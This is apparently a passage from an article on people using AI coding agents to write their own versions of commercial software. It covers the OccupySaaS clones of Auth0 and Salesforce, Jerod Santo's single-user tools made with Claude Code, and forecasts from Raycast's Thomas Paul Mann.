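Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt*, published on 4 November, describes OccupySaaS, a project to copy a different kind of software, services that run on their owners' servers. Its developers use AI to write open-source versions of Auth0, which handles logins for other companies' websites, and Salesforce, which stores a company's records of its customers. They call their versions ZeroAuthy and SalesCompel. Because the developers have no program to take apart, they work from public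 documentation and from how the services respond to other software.

These services may be easier to imitate than Photoshop in one respect. Their makers publish exact descriptions of what each request should return so that other programs can connect to them. An agent can turn those descriptions into tests, but nobody has published a similar description of how Photoshop's brushes should feel.

Running the copy is much harder. A designer only has to install PhotoCraft, but a company that replaces Auth0 has to keep a server running around the clock. If the server fails, no customer can log in, and if it has a security hole, an attacker may get into every account. Companies pay Auth0 largely to handle this for them. Salesforce customers would also have to move years of records and many connected programs. OccupySaaS could still be useful to a small firm with a capable engineer, or to a large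 one that wants a believable threat to leave when it renegotiates its contract.

### Small programs for one person

Some programmers think copying big products is the wrong goal. In *Vibe cloning all the things* (2026), published in October, the software developer Jerod Santo described asking Claude Code for a replacement whenever a program has a confusing screen, lacks a feature or costs too much. The replacement contains only the parts Santo uses.

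One of them, Snip, cuts short sections out of long videos. Santo had been using LosslessCut, a free open-source program that does this well but lacks some familiar keyboard shortcuts and has many functions Santo never needed. Snip took fifteen minutes to make. The other, Loop, sends sound from one program to another on a Mac. Years earlier, Santo had bought Loopback, a commercial program that does this, but ran into a $99 charge when installing it on a new computer. Claude produced a working substitute from one prompt.

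LosslessCut is free, so only Loopback's maker lost a sale. But Santo's method avoids most of the problems that have held ArtCraft back. A program with one user doesn't need to match Photoshop's features or open other people's files, and the user who notices a fault can have it fixed in minutes.

Thomas Paul Mann, who runs the software company Raycast, told Platformer that within three years, people could have made 30 to 50 percent of the software on their Macs themselves. Mann sells Glaze, a tool for making such programs, so he has a financial interest in the forecast. His percentages also refer to the number of programs, not the time or money people spend on them. For example, someone with Photoshop and nine homemade utilities would have made 90 percent of their software while still paying Adobe.

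Platformer's Casey Newton had a more basic doubt, because most people never even replace the notes app that came with their computer. Newton can't write code but has made several programs with Glaze, including a to-do list that illustrates each finished task with a superhero. But Newton writes about technology for a living, and so is far more likely than most people to try.

Mann and Santo largely agree about which companies are safe. Mann thinks businesses will keep the services that hold their records and documents, even if they use them through agents instead of opening them directly. Mann says people at Raycast no longer open many of the tools they used to rely on. Santo advises software makers to become the place where people keep their important records, or to help people host and secure the programs they make themselves.

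Some of Adobe's customers could replace its software with a small program written by AI, but others will not. A magazine with twenty years of InDesign files will not ask Claude to write a small page layout program. But someone who pays $23 a month for Photoshop only to resize product photographs and add a logo could have an agent write a two-button program for that in an afternoon, and it wouldn't have to look like Photoshop.
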